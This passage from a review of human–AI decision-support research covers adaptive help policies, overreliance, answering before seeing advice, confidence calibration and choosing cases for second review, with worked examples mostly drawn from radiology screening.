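The system shows advice on the next dense scan because advice has the lower score. Advice has a slightly higher estimated chance of a mistake, but the system has tried it only three times. If the radiologist gets this scan right, the score stays at about -0.25 and the system shows advice again. If the radiologist gets it wrong, the estimate for advice rises to 2/5, or 0.40, and the bonus falls to 0.45, which gives a new score of -0.05. Because the system has tried advice so few times, this one mistake is enough to make it show the following dense scan without help.

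A second version of Modiste looks up the eight most similar past cases and compares the user's error rates under each form of help. It picks the form of help at random for the first 25 cases and occasionally after that.

Bhatt and colleagues tested both versions with 80 online workers. Thirty of them named the animals in 100 pictures, most of which the researchers had degraded until they were hard to recognise. For each picture, they saw an AI's answer, a summary of other people's answers, or no help. The researchers made the AI reliable only for deer and cats, and the other people's answers useful only for horses and frogs. Users of the second version made fewer mistakes than people in any other group, including those who always got the same help, but each group had only five people. The researchers had also planted the same pattern for every user, so the result shows that Modiste can find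 such a pattern but provides little evidence about whether different people need different help.

The other 50 workers answered 60 multiple-choice questions with or without answers from GPT-3.5, an older language model. The model was right on 87–91% of questions in biology, computer science and US foreign policy, but on only 29% in elementary mathematics, where the researchers had deliberately lowered its accuracy. Modiste's users did better than people working alone, but on average no better than people who always saw the model's answers. For many users who were good at mathematics, Modiste learned to hide the model's answers on mathematics questions. Most people benefited from the model on the other topics, so a personal policy could add little.

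These results cover only each person's last ten cases, so they leave out users' mistakes while Modiste was still trying out different kinds of help. A personal policy also has to beat one learned from other people. In simulations of the picture task, a shared policy based on ten other users came closer to the best possible accuracy than the LinUCB version of Modiste did, but the second version beat both.

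### Learning from a log of earlier decisions

In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) gave 142 people randomly chosen forms of help, used the resulting data to train policies for choosing help, and tested those policies on new people. In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns from stored records which actions lead to the best results. Designers can inspect an offline policy before anyone uses it.

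Participants read about a fictional person and chose the better of two sets of exercises for them. Pilates and yoga, for instance, were better than running and rope skipping for someone who wanted to become more flexible. A simulated AI recommended the better set on about three-quarters of the questions. When it recommended the worse one, it gave a true but unhelpful reason, for example that running would make the person work as hard as they could.

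The policy based its choice on five facts, which together make up the state:

- the user's need for cognition, low or high
- which of four considerations decided the question (intensity, the person's goal, a medical condition or safety)
- whether the AI's answer was right
- whether the user had been right on at least 60% of earlier questions about that consideration
- whether the user had done well on three unaided questions at the start

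In each of the 64 possible states, the policy could give no help, show an explanation alone, show advice with an explanation, or offer a button that revealed both.

Need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking, reflects motivation rather than ability. People who score high tend to seek out more information and process it more deeply. Buçinca and colleagues measured it with four questions from a longer questionnaire and split people at the median score into low and high groups.

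The reward tells the program what counts as a good result:

r = (1 − λ)p + λd

Here p is 1 if the user answers the current question correctly and 0 otherwise. Similarly, d is 1 if the user later correctly answers an unaided test question on the same consideration, and 0 otherwise. The weight λ ranges from 0, where only current accuracy counts, to 1, where only later learning counts. If λ is 0.25, help that leads to a right answer now and a wrong one later scores 0.75, and help that leads to a wrong answer now and a right one later scores 0.25.

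The program kept a table with a value Q for every state and action, and updated it repeatedly from the log:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the state, a is the action, s′ is the state at the user's next question, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest value of any action a′ in that state. The step size η sets how much each record changes the value, and the discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. The finished policy takes the action with the highest Q in each state.

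The log contained 3,408 decisions across 256 combinations of state and action, an average of about 13 per combination, so chance probably influenced some of the policy's choices.

Buçinca and colleagues trained one policy for accuracy (λ = 0, γ = 0) and another for learning (λ = 1, γ = 0.99). The accuracy policy mostly gave advice with an explanation when the AI was right, and withheld it when the AI was wrong. For people with low need for cognition, it sometimes offered the button when the AI was wrong. In the log, these people had pressed the button only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for people with high need for cognition, so offering it was almost the same as giving no help.

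The first experiment had 316 participants and compared the two policies with fixed help, which meant advice and an explanation on every question. The second had 964 participants and added three groups. One saw only explanations, one got random help, and one got a policy that gave accuracy and learning equal weight.

| Comparison | Low need for cognition | High need for cognition |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answers with help** | | |
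| Accuracy policy against fixed help, experiment 1 | Better | Better |
| Accuracy policy against learning policy, experiment 1 | No significant difference | Better |
| Accuracy policy against fixed help, explanations alone and random help, experiment 2 | Better | Better |
| Accuracy policy against learning policy, experiment 2 | Better | Better |
| **Correct answers on later unaided tests** | | |
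| Learning policy against fixed help, experiment 1 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Learning policy against accuracy policy, experiment 1 | Better | No significant difference |
| All policies, experiment 2 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

People in both groups and both experiments therefore did better with the accuracy policy than with fixed help. In the first experiment, people with high need for cognition who used the policy were right 75% of the time, compared with 59% for people without help and 71% for the AI alone. In the second experiment, people with low need for cognition were right 77% of the time with the policy, compared with 73% for the AI.

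The learning policy never beat fixed help. It beat only the accuracy policy, and only among people with low need for cognition in the first experiment. The second experiment did not replicate that result. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that it offered help on too few questions for people to learn from. In the second experiment, people with low need for cognition learned more from explanations alone than from fixed help, but they also followed the AI more often when it was wrong.

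The accuracy results have a serious weakness, because the researchers gave the policy information about whether the AI was right, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. Each question had only two options, so when the AI was wrong, a program with this information could have worked out the correct answer and given it to the user. This makes the comparison with the AI alone unfair. A hospital would have to use the AI's confidence instead, which misses some mistakes. In the income experiment by Behzad and colleagues, for example, confidence fell below the AI's average accuracy on only half of its errors. Harvard's engineering school says in a news release that the system accounts for how confident the AI is, but the policies in these experiments had much better information than that.

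*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), a revised account of the same experiments, argues that reinforcement learning suits this problem better than a bandit because help on one case can change how people behave on later ones. The argument is plausible, but the results do not yet support it. The successful accuracy policy had γ set to 0, so it ignored later cases just as a bandit would. The learning policy accounted for later cases but did much less well.

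### Overreliance as a personal trait

A system might learn faster if it could identify users who tend to accept bad advice. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) looked for this tendency by having participants play a doctor treating sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules linking symptoms to medicines. One medicine was best, another was acceptable, and the rest were wrong. The AI recommended the best one 60% of the time, the acceptable one 20% and a wrong one 20%.

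In an experiment with 316 people, some worked against on-screen timers, and some saw the AI's recommendation only after giving an initial judgement. Time pressure made everyone faster, but it also raised overreliance among people who saw the recommendation straight away.

Swaroop and colleagues defined a person's overreliance rate as the share of the AI's wrong or second-best recommendations that the person's final answer matched. They called the half of users with the higher rates overreliers. Overreliers in the first ten minutes tended to be overreliers in the next ten, with or without timers.

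That stability may depend on working conditions. In an earlier experiment that alternated timed and untimed periods, overreliance in an initial timed period predicted later overreliance, but overreliance in an initial untimed period did not. The measure may also partly reflect skill or effort, since a hurried person could find the second-best medicine without help from the AI.

Personality questionnaires were of little use for spotting overreliers. The first study found only marginal correlations with standard personality traits. In the first experiment of a follow-up, overreliers scored lower on need for cognition and openness to experience. In the second experiment, neither difference was statistically significant, although overreliers scored lower on willingness to consider opposing opinions.

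The follow-up, *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025), tested for overreliance more directly, using probe questions on which the AI gave deliberately wrong advice. In an experiment with 147 people, answers to two probes identified those who over-relied on the AI with 92% accuracy. Adding response times or personality scores did not improve the accuracy.

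A second experiment, with 526 people, sorted users with two probes, which took about six minutes, and then gave each group a different policy. The policy for overreliers showed advice straight away when the AI was certain and none when it was uncertain. The policy for other users almost always showed advice straight away, even when the AI was uncertain, on the theory that these users would check it. The researchers again defined the AI as "uncertain" when its advice was in fact wrong.

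The table shows how far users' average scores were above or below the AI's, in percentage points. A best answer scored 1 and a second-best answer 0.5.

| Policy | Overreliers | Other users | Other users' time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the user's group | +3 | +5 | 50.6 seconds |
| Meant for the opposite group | -3 | +8 | 39.8 seconds |
| Advice straight away on every question | -3 | +9 | 43.5 seconds |
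| Random | -10 | +9 | 48.6 seconds |

Matching the policy to the user's group significantly helped overreliers. It did not help other users, and it slowed them down compared with two of the alternatives. Across all users, the policies did not differ significantly in accuracy. The matched policy and giving advice on every question both averaged 4 points above the AI.

The table also suggests that sorting users was unnecessary. Overreliers with the matched policy and other users with the opposite group's policy got the same treatment, which hid advice when the AI was wrong. They scored 3 and 8 points above the AI, respectively. If everyone had received that treatment, the average score would therefore have been 5 or 6 points above the AI's, at least as good as with the matched policy, and other users would have worked faster. The gain for overreliers seems to have come from knowing when the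 AI was wrong, which would help any user.

The matched policy may also have changed the user habits it relied on, and a policy trained on how people behave with one mix of help can fail when it changes that mix. Users who were not overreliers followed only 18% of the AI's wrong answers when they got random help throughout, but 41% when the policy was matched to them. Swaroop and colleagues suspect that users with the matched policy had too little time to learn to check the advice before the policy took over.

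### Using a learned policy at work

Modiste's users got 60 or 100 cases each and learned the correct answer immediately. A radiologist reads far more scans but makes mistakes on few of them. Suppose a radiologist is wrong on 2% of scans with one form of help and on 1% with another. Detecting this difference reliably would take about 2,300 scans with each form, according to a standard calculation. Separating scans by type, as Modiste does, would increase the total. Pooling data from many radiologists would speed up learning, but the help would be less tailored to each radiologist.

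Screening outcomes also arrive late, if at all. Tests after a recall usually show whether it was needed, but a missed cancer can go undetected for years. A system that counted every decision not to recall as correct would learn to favour whatever help produced the fewest recalls, even if it led to more missed cancers. Bhatt and colleagues say that Modiste would need changes to handle delayed feedback.

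Hiding advice has its own risks. In the first alien study, people without time pressure overrelied on immediate advice more when it appeared on only some questions than when it appeared on every question. A policy that hides doubtful advice could therefore make the remaining advice more persuasive, including any wrong advice that the AI rates with high confidence. The policy will also sometimes hide correct advice, so a hospital would have to decide in advance who is responsible when the AI flags a cancer and the policy hides the finding.

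Learned policies also collect sensitive information about staff. A record showing that a doctor dislikes effortful thinking or accepts bad advice could affect their pay or promotion. Buçinca and colleagues argue that users, rather than managers, should decide which traits a system tracks and what goal it pursues. Probe questions are even harder to justify, because deliberately wrong advice about a real patient could cause harm. Old cases with known answers would be safer, but doctors might recognise them as tests and be more careful than usual.

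None of the studies described here tested a learned policy on professionals doing their own work. The closest to a replication is the follow-up on overreliance, which came from largely the same research group and also used online volunteers. Research published in 2026 still uses online tasks. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) developed a method for choosing which cases an AI should decide alone and which should go to a person, and tested it on fact-checking. It found that people underused the AI's predictions and put in less effort when those predictions were confident.

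Buçinca and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to experts, because earlier research found that experts and online workers use AI advice in similar ways. Even if the general method does carry over, the learned policies may not. The exercise policy learned from people who were often wrong without help, so it could show experts advice they do not need. A hospital would probably have to collect a new log from its own staff, some of whom would get unhelpful advice in the meantime.

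## Asking for a judgement and a confidence rating before the decision is final

A clinic can find out what a radiologist thinks by asking before the AI's advice appears. Recent trials with doctors give little support to the idea that asking first also improves decisions. Some researchers have argued that it does, because people who have already worked out an answer are less likely to accept wrong advice. But an answer recorded before the advice is still the only direct evidence that the advice changed a particular decision.

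### Three different requests

A system can ask the user for an initial judgement before showing the advice, or for a confidence rating before or after showing it. These are separate steps with different uses.

| Request | Main uses | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Initial judgement before advice | Detecting switches; comparing users' accuracy before and after advice | How firmly the user held the answer |
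| Confidence rating before advice | Checking the user's calibration; weighing the user's answer against the AI's | Whether the user later switched |
| Confidence rating after advice | Recording how sure the user is of the final decision | How much of that confidence came from the AI |

A confidence rating alone does not show whether someone changed their judgement after seeing the AI's advice. If a radiologist decides on "recall", as the AI advised, with 60% confidence, they may have favoured recall from the start but had doubts, or they may have reluctantly switched from "no recall".

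In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) asked 69 physicians to diagnose 12 chest X-rays each, some with AI advice and some without. The researchers recorded only one diagnosis and one confidence rating per X-ray, after any advice had appeared. When the AI was right, physicians who saw its diagnosis were correct 64% of the time, compared with 45% for physicians who didn't. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 27% and 24%.

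The researchers take the low accuracy on X-rays the AI got wrong as a sign that physicians trusted it too much. However, physicians without AI did just as badly on those X-rays, which were probably harder, as the researchers also note. Some physicians may have changed right answers to the AI's wrong ones while others improved after a second look, but nobody can tell without their initial judgements.

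### Answering first as a way to make people think

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied cognitive forcing to AI decision support. A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick, habitual judgement at the moment of decision and prompts the person to reason. Medicine already used such steps, including checklists, diagnostic time-outs and requests to rule out an alternative diagnosis.

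They argued that people rarely weigh each piece of AI advice, because doing so takes effort. Instead, people decide how much to follow the AI based on their general impression of how good it is. A user who has already chosen an answer has a reason to read the explanation when the AI disagrees. Answering first may also reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A radiologist who reads the AI's advice to "recall" a patient before looking at the scan may search mainly for signs of cancer.

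In their experiment, 199 online workers looked at pictures of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the pictures. Two designs showed its advice and explanation immediately. Three others used cognitive forcing. In one, people answered before seeing the advice and could then revise their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the advice, and in the third, they clicked a button to see it.

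| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Immediate advice | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance but did not raise overall accuracy, so people must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. Judging from the averages, they chose correctly in those cases about 67% of the time, compared with 72% when advice was shown immediately. On these figures, d' (a measure of how well people tell right advice from wrong) rose from about 0.2 to 0.5. That would mean people judged advice better as well as rejecting it more often, but the estimate is rough and covers all advice, including advice that matched what people already thought.

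The experiment is also weaker evidence for asking people to answer first than its frequent citation suggests. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so a 30-second wait may work as well as an initial judgement. When Buçinca and colleagues scored the complete answer (the ingredient and its replacement), overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

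### Trials with doctors

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of using a version of GPT-4 they had set up for diagnosis. Seventy American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. One group saw the AI's analysis from the start. The other group answered first, using conventional resources such as medical databases. They then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, read its analysis, and kept or revised their answers.

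Physicians who saw the AI first scored 85% on average, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The second group's initial answers, which also served as the trial's baseline without AI, scored 75%. The AI alone scored 87%. The group that saw the AI first did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient most, and this difference was significant.

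One possible reason is that physicians who had already answered were too slow to drop their answers in favor of a more accurate AI's. Another is that they got worse advice. The researchers compared 29 cases from each group. The AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's own in 48% of cases when the physician had answered first, but in only 3% when the AI had gone first. The physician's answers seem to have influenced the AI even though it was instructed to ignore them.

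A hospital could avoid this by running the AI on the case before giving it the user's answer. In breast screening, for example, software can score the images without any input from the radiologist. The trial is therefore better evidence about pasting an answer into a chatbot than about forming one first.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested having people answer before they saw the recommendation of an AI that got steadily worse. They asked 48 participants to classify 40 heart-sound recordings as normal or abnormal. The researchers describe the participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before hearing each recording. The other half listened, answered and rated their confidence, then saw the recommendation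 and could change their answer.

The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but they set its recommendations to be right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong. Participants did not learn whether their answers were correct.

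Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, the group that answered first got 52% right, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's advice first, although the researchers had predicted that answering first would protect people from the failing AI. All the advice in that block was wrong, so every error meant following it, which the answer-first group did 48% of the time and the advice-first group 35%.

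The pattern across the four blocks differed significantly between the groups, but their overall accuracy did not. Comparing the last block using the reported averages and spreads gives a p-value of about 0.09, so that gap alone could be due to chance. The trial provides no sign that answering first helped and only weak evidence that it does harm. The fixed order of the blocks and the mismatched pictures also make the cause of the difference hard to identify.

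It is clearer that the advice did harm. Among people who answered first, accuracy before the advice did not change significantly across the blocks, but once the AI's reliability had dropped to 60% or below, their final decisions were less accurate than their unaided answers. They also lost confidence in their own answers faster than they lost trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the stated 96% accuracy led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Only 12.5% of all participants reported noticing that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% did so when asked directly about changes.

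The idea that answering first makes people more stubborn does not easily explain the results of both trials. Stubbornness would lower accuracy when the AI is good, as it may have with GPT-4, but it would raise accuracy when the AI is failing, and answering first apparently did not help in the heart sound trial.

Recording doctors' initial judgements could still help a hospital notice such a failure. Suppose doctors are right on 75% of cases unaided, each case has two possible answers, and the doctors' mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI is 90% accurate, the doctors will disagree with it on 30% of cases. If its accuracy falls to 60%, disagreements rise to 45%, and if it falls to zero, they rise to 75%. A program could count these disagreements without access to the correct answers. A rise would give the hospital a reason to check, though it would not show whether the doctors, the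 patients or the AI had changed.

### Overconfidence and underconfidence

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, argue that people use advice badly when their confidence is poorly calibrated. They divide initial judgements into four types:

- **Sure and right:** the user has good reason to reject opposing advice.
- **Sure and wrong:** the user is overconfident and may reject advice that would correct the mistake.
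- **Unsure and right:** the user is underconfident and may drop a correct answer for a wrong one.
- **Unsure and wrong:** the user has good reason to accept opposing advice.

To measure calibration over many decisions, they use expected calibration error, or ECE. It groups decisions with similar confidence ratings, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps:

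ECE = Σ (nᵦ/N) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here b is a group of decisions, nᵦ is the number of decisions in it, and N is the total number of decisions. An ECE of zero means perfect calibration.

Suppose a radiologist makes ten decisions, five with 90% confidence and five with 60%.

| Confidence | Decisions | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 2 | 60% | 30 points |
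| 60% | 5 | 4 | 1 | 80% | 20 points |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.25, even though the average confidence (75%) is only 5 percentage points above the overall accuracy (70%). The radiologist is overconfident on two decisions and underconfident on four, and these errors almost cancel out in the averages.

Now suppose an AI reports 75% confidence on all ten cases and is right on eight. Its two mistakes are on cases where the radiologist was unsure but right. If the radiologist always goes with the more confident answer, they keep both of their confident mistakes, replace two right answers with wrong ones, and fix one mistake. They end with six right answers, one fewer than they started with and two fewer than the AI.

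If the radiologist had instead been 60% sure on the two cases they confidently got wrong and 90% sure on the two the AI got wrong, the same rule would have produced ten right answers. Average confidence would still be 75%, and the ECE would have dropped only to 0.15. The example is deliberately extreme, but it shows why users need to be more confident on the right cases, not just less confident overall. Ten decisions are also far too few to judge a real person's calibration, because one more mistake in a group of five lowers its accuracy by 20 points.

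Ma and colleagues tested their argument in three online studies. In all of them, participants judged from census information whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

In the first study, 94 people made 20 decisions each with an AI that was right 75% of the time. They gave an initial judgement and a confidence rating, saw the AI's advice, and then made a final decision. When they disagreed with the AI, their final decisions were wrong more often if their confidence had not matched the correctness of their first answer. People with a higher expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, also overrelied and underrelied on the AI more often, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.40 respectively.

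Those correlations may partly reflect skill. The researchers counted every wrong final answer as overreliance if the AI was wrong and as underreliance if the AI was right. Someone who was bad at judging incomes but thought they were good at it would score high on all three measures, even if they paid no attention to the AI.

The second study compared three ways to improve calibration among 241 people who worked without AI. One group had to think of features that favoured the opposite answer and the most likely reason they might be wrong before rating their confidence. Another group could bet up to ten coins on each answer. A third group first made 20 practice decisions, learned the correct answer to each, and saw a chart comparing their confidence with their accuracy. A control group only answered and rated their confidence.

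All three methods improved accuracy, but only thinking of the opposite and feedback improved calibration. Betting may not have improved calibration because the stakes were too low, since 200 coins were worth one dollar and the largest bet risked five cents. The control group rated their own confidence as more appropriate than the two better-calibrated groups did, so users may not realise that they need this help.

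In the third study, 117 people worked with an AI that showed its confidence, and some received feedback to help them calibrate their own. Those who received feedback were better calibrated, and when they disagreed with the AI, they more often chose the more confident party's answer. They also showed less underreliance on the AI, and their final accuracy was higher than that of people without feedback and above the AI's 75%.

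Better use of advice may have contributed little to that result. The feedback group averaged 78% before seeing any advice, and its final accuracy was not significantly higher. It had also practised on 20 extra questions with the correct answers, so it may simply have learned the task. When people disagreed with the AI, the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, and overreliance was also similar.

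However, when the AI was confident and wrong, or unsure and right, people with feedback made more errors than people without it. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend checking the AI's calibration before trying to improve users' calibration.

### Confidence drifts towards the AI's

Users' confidence can change once they start working with an AI, even if it was well calibrated before. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people to make 120 income judgements in three stages of 40. They worked alone in the first and third stages and with an AI in the second. The AI was right 80% of the time and reported an average confidence of 80.4%. Participants' unaided answers were right 64% of the time.

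In the second stage, people's confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's average confidence, although they rated each answer before seeing the AI's. In the third stage, when they worked alone again, their confidence was still closer to the AI's than at the start. Their accuracy had not changed significantly.

This made calibration worse for most people. In the second stage, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards 80% took them further from their actual accuracy. In the first stage, more confident people were slightly more accurate, but that relationship was no longer statistically significant in the later stages.

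Telling people after each decision whether they had been right reduced the drift. Radiologists rarely get such quick feedback, so the drift could be stronger in their work. Nobody in the experiment completed all three stages without an AI, so some of the change may have come from practice. The study also covered only a single session with online volunteers.

The AI's confidence had a stronger effect on ratings given after the advice. Among people who used the AI as an advisor, average confidence differed from the AI's average by 7.9 percentage points for initial judgements and 3.0 points for final decisions. The difference for final decisions was smaller when people had agreed with the AI than when they had rejected its answer.

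A rating given after the advice therefore partly reflects the AI's confidence. It shows a colleague how sure the radiologist now feels, but a hospital should not treat it as independent support for the AI's answer. If the AI and the radiologist both report 80%, the radiologist's figure may add almost no information.

AI advice can also make people less willing to say they don't know. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people withheld judgement 35% of the time without access to AI advice and 1% of the time with it. Paying people for accuracy raised the rate with AI advice only to 7%. A clinic that wants to know when its staff are unsure should ask them before showing the advice.

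Asking early does not fully solve the problem, because confidence in initial judgements drifted too. A hospital would need to compare users' confidence ratings with their results regularly, because a calibration check from their first week may no longer hold.

### Combining answers by confidence

Instead of leaving users to compare their confidence with the AI's, a formula can do it. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of one of two outcomes:

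p = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + βₕxₕ + βₘxₘ))

Here p is the estimated probability that the first of the two options, say "recall", is correct. The number xₕ is the person's confidence, positive if they chose "recall" and negative if they chose "no recall", and xₘ is the same for the machine. The weights βₕ and βₘ set how much each party's confidence counts, and β₀ allows for one option being correct more often than the other. A computer learns the three β values from earlier cases with known answers.

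Suppose confidence runs from 0 for a guess to 1 for certainty, and the weights are β₀ = 0, βₕ = 1 and βₘ = 2. A radiologist answers "no recall" with confidence 0.9, and the AI predicts "recall" with confidence 0.6. The sum is −0.9 + 1.2 = 0.3, so p is about 57% and the combined answer is "recall". If the AI's confidence were only 0.4, the sum would be −0.1, p would be about 48%, and the combined answer would be "no recall".

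The researchers tested this method on existing data in which people and machines had answered separately. In one task, 171 neuroscientists and three versions of the language model Llama 2 tried to tell the real summary of a study from a version with altered results. The models were slightly more accurate than the people, but adding a human's answers to those of one or more models always improved accuracy, and pairing a model with a human worked better than pairing it with another model.

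This worked because people and models tended to make different mistakes, and because both were more accurate when they were more confident. When the researchers removed confidence from the formula and kept only the answers, teams with a human no longer reliably beat teams of models.

In the other task, people and image classifiers named objects in distorted pictures. Adding a human improved accuracy here too, but taking confidence into account made no difference for the human–machine teams. The classifiers gave almost every answer a high confidence rating, so their ratings were not very informative. A hospital could therefore get most of the benefit just by counting a second, independent answer.

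*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022) introduced the picture data and an earlier, more complicated formula. It found that pairing a person with a machine can help more than pairing them with a second person, even if the machine is less accurate than either person. Two people may share mistakes that a machine does not make.

Yáñez and colleagues deliberately chose models only slightly better than the experts, because the weaker partner has little to add when the other is far better. Current models are much stronger than Llama 2, so human answers might contribute less on the same task. The formula makes the final decision unless the clinic shows its result to the user as further advice.

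The formula also needs initial judgements. If a radiologist gave an answer and a rating after seeing the AI's, the formula would partly count the AI's opinion twice. Li and colleagues found a related problem in a group where the more confident party's answer automatically became the final decision. Final decisions in that group tended to be less accurate when people's confidence was more poorly calibrated.

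### Time, annoyance and wrong first answers

Answering twice takes longer. In the GPT-4 trial, physicians who answered first spent an average of 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 seconds for those who saw the AI first. The difference was not statistically significant, but it grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions. An extra minute or so matters little in a difficult diagnosis that takes ten minutes, but it would matter much more in screening, where a radiologist reads many scans and most are normal.

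People also dislike some of the steps that make them think. In the meal experiment, people rated the cognitive forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice. People who trusted and liked a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. Ma and colleagues found that thinking of the opposite was more mentally demanding than the other methods. Feedback was no less pleasant than simply answering, but it required an extra practice session.

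The benefits may also be uneven. Buçinca and colleagues report that cognitive forcing helped people with high need for cognition (those who enjoy effortful thinking) more than others. When the AI was wrong, the share of complete answers that this group got right rose from 2% to 11%, while the other group's share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant change. But both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient, so the size of the inequality depends on the measure.

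Users may treat the request as a formality. In the GPT-4 trial, all six physicians who departed from the instructions were in the group that had to answer first, and some had pasted in the case without their own answers. This happened in a one-hour paid session with a researcher available to help. A radiologist under pressure could enter "no recall, 80%" for every scan and start thinking only when the advice appears. The system would then record a switch whenever the radiologist decided to recall a woman on the AI's advice, even though the radiologist had made no real initial judgement.

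None of the trials described here followed users long enough to show how quickly such habits form. A clinic could look for them by checking whether users answer too quickly, whether their ratings vary, and whether they make more mistakes when their ratings are low. Asking for ratings only when the user and the AI disagree could save effort, but the request would reveal the disagreement and could influence the rating.

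Finally, users may stick with a wrong first answer. According to the literature review in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people often give less weight to advice that is further from their initial judgement, although clinicians have sometimes moved towards an algorithm's estimate even when they strongly disagreed with it at first.

For numerical estimates, researchers measure the AI's influence with the weight of advice, which is the distance the user moves divided by the distance between the user's initial estimate and the AI's. If a pathologist first estimates that 20% of the cells in a sample are cancerous, the AI says 40%, and the final estimate is 30%, the weight is (30 − 20)/(40 − 20) = 0.5. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology experts, found an average weight of 0.51, so on average the experts moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate even though they had first made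 their own. The AI influenced them more under time pressure.

Switch rates vary widely even between similar tasks. In the third study by Ma and colleagues, people who had received feedback switched in 27% of disagreements. Figures from Li and colleagues imply a rate of about 62% among people using the AI as an advisor. One likely reason is that Ma's participants were slightly more accurate than their AI, while Li's were much less accurate than theirs.

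Experts can keep wrong answers even when the AI is reliable. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasounds, half of which showed a severely narrowed aortic valve. Without AI, they misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases. The AI flagged every severe case, but the cardiologists' misdiagnosis rate fell only slightly with its help. Most of the errors involved a form of the disease in which blood pressure differs less across the valve. The study did not compare seeing the AI's answer before and after making a judgement, so it cannot show whether the cardiologists would have corrected more of these errors if they had seen the AI's answer first.

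## Which cases should go to a second person

Once a clinic records initial judgements, final decisions and confidence ratings, it can use them to choose cases for a second reviewer. Average figures from ten datasets suggest that reviewing cases where users rejected the AI's advice would raise accuracy by about four percentage points, while reviewing cases where the AI changed the user's mind would slightly lower it.

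### Four triggers

| Trigger | What the clinic must record | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user switched | Initial judgement, AI's advice, final decision | Wrong advice that the user accepted | Right advice that the user rejected; errors the user and the AI both made |
| The user and the AI disagree | Initial judgement, AI's independent answer | Any error that only one of them made | Errors they both made |
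| The user or the AI is unsure | A confidence rating from either | Errors on doubtful cases, including shared ones | Confident errors |
| The case is high-risk | Facts about the patient, or the harm a mistake would do | Errors on the chosen cases, including shared ones | Errors on all other cases |

A disagreement trigger sends a case to a second person when the user's initial judgement differs from the AI's advice. It covers every case that a change trigger does, because users can only switch to the AI's answer if they first disagreed with it. It also covers refusals, in which the user keeps their initial judgement. Neither trigger can catch a mistake that the user and the AI both made, because their answers match from the start.

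A disagreement trigger works best with answers that users give before they see any advice. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, asked 416 people to check AI outputs, for example by judging whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. They combined the answers in groups of three and compared them with those of a language model, Sonnet. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, unaided groups were right 36.7% of the time, while groups that had seen three candidate answers from Sonnet were right 20.6% of the time. The comparison was observational, so other differences may have contributed. But if advice has this effect, a clinic that compares the AI's answer with an advised user's answer will miss many of the AI's mistakes.

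### When a review improves accuracy

If the reviewer's answer replaces the existing decision, accuracy rises only when the reviewer is right more often on the selected cases than the existing decisions are. The change in the number of correct decisions is:

n × (r − f)

A second review changes the number of correct decisions by n(r − f), where n is the number of cases reviewed, r is the share that the reviewer gets right, and f is the share that were already right. If a clinic reviews 200 cases and 75% of the original decisions were right, a reviewer who gets 80% right adds 10 correct decisions, and one who gets 70% right removes 10. A hospital that counts only the mistakes its reviewers correct will overestimate the benefit, because reviewers also overturn correct decisions.

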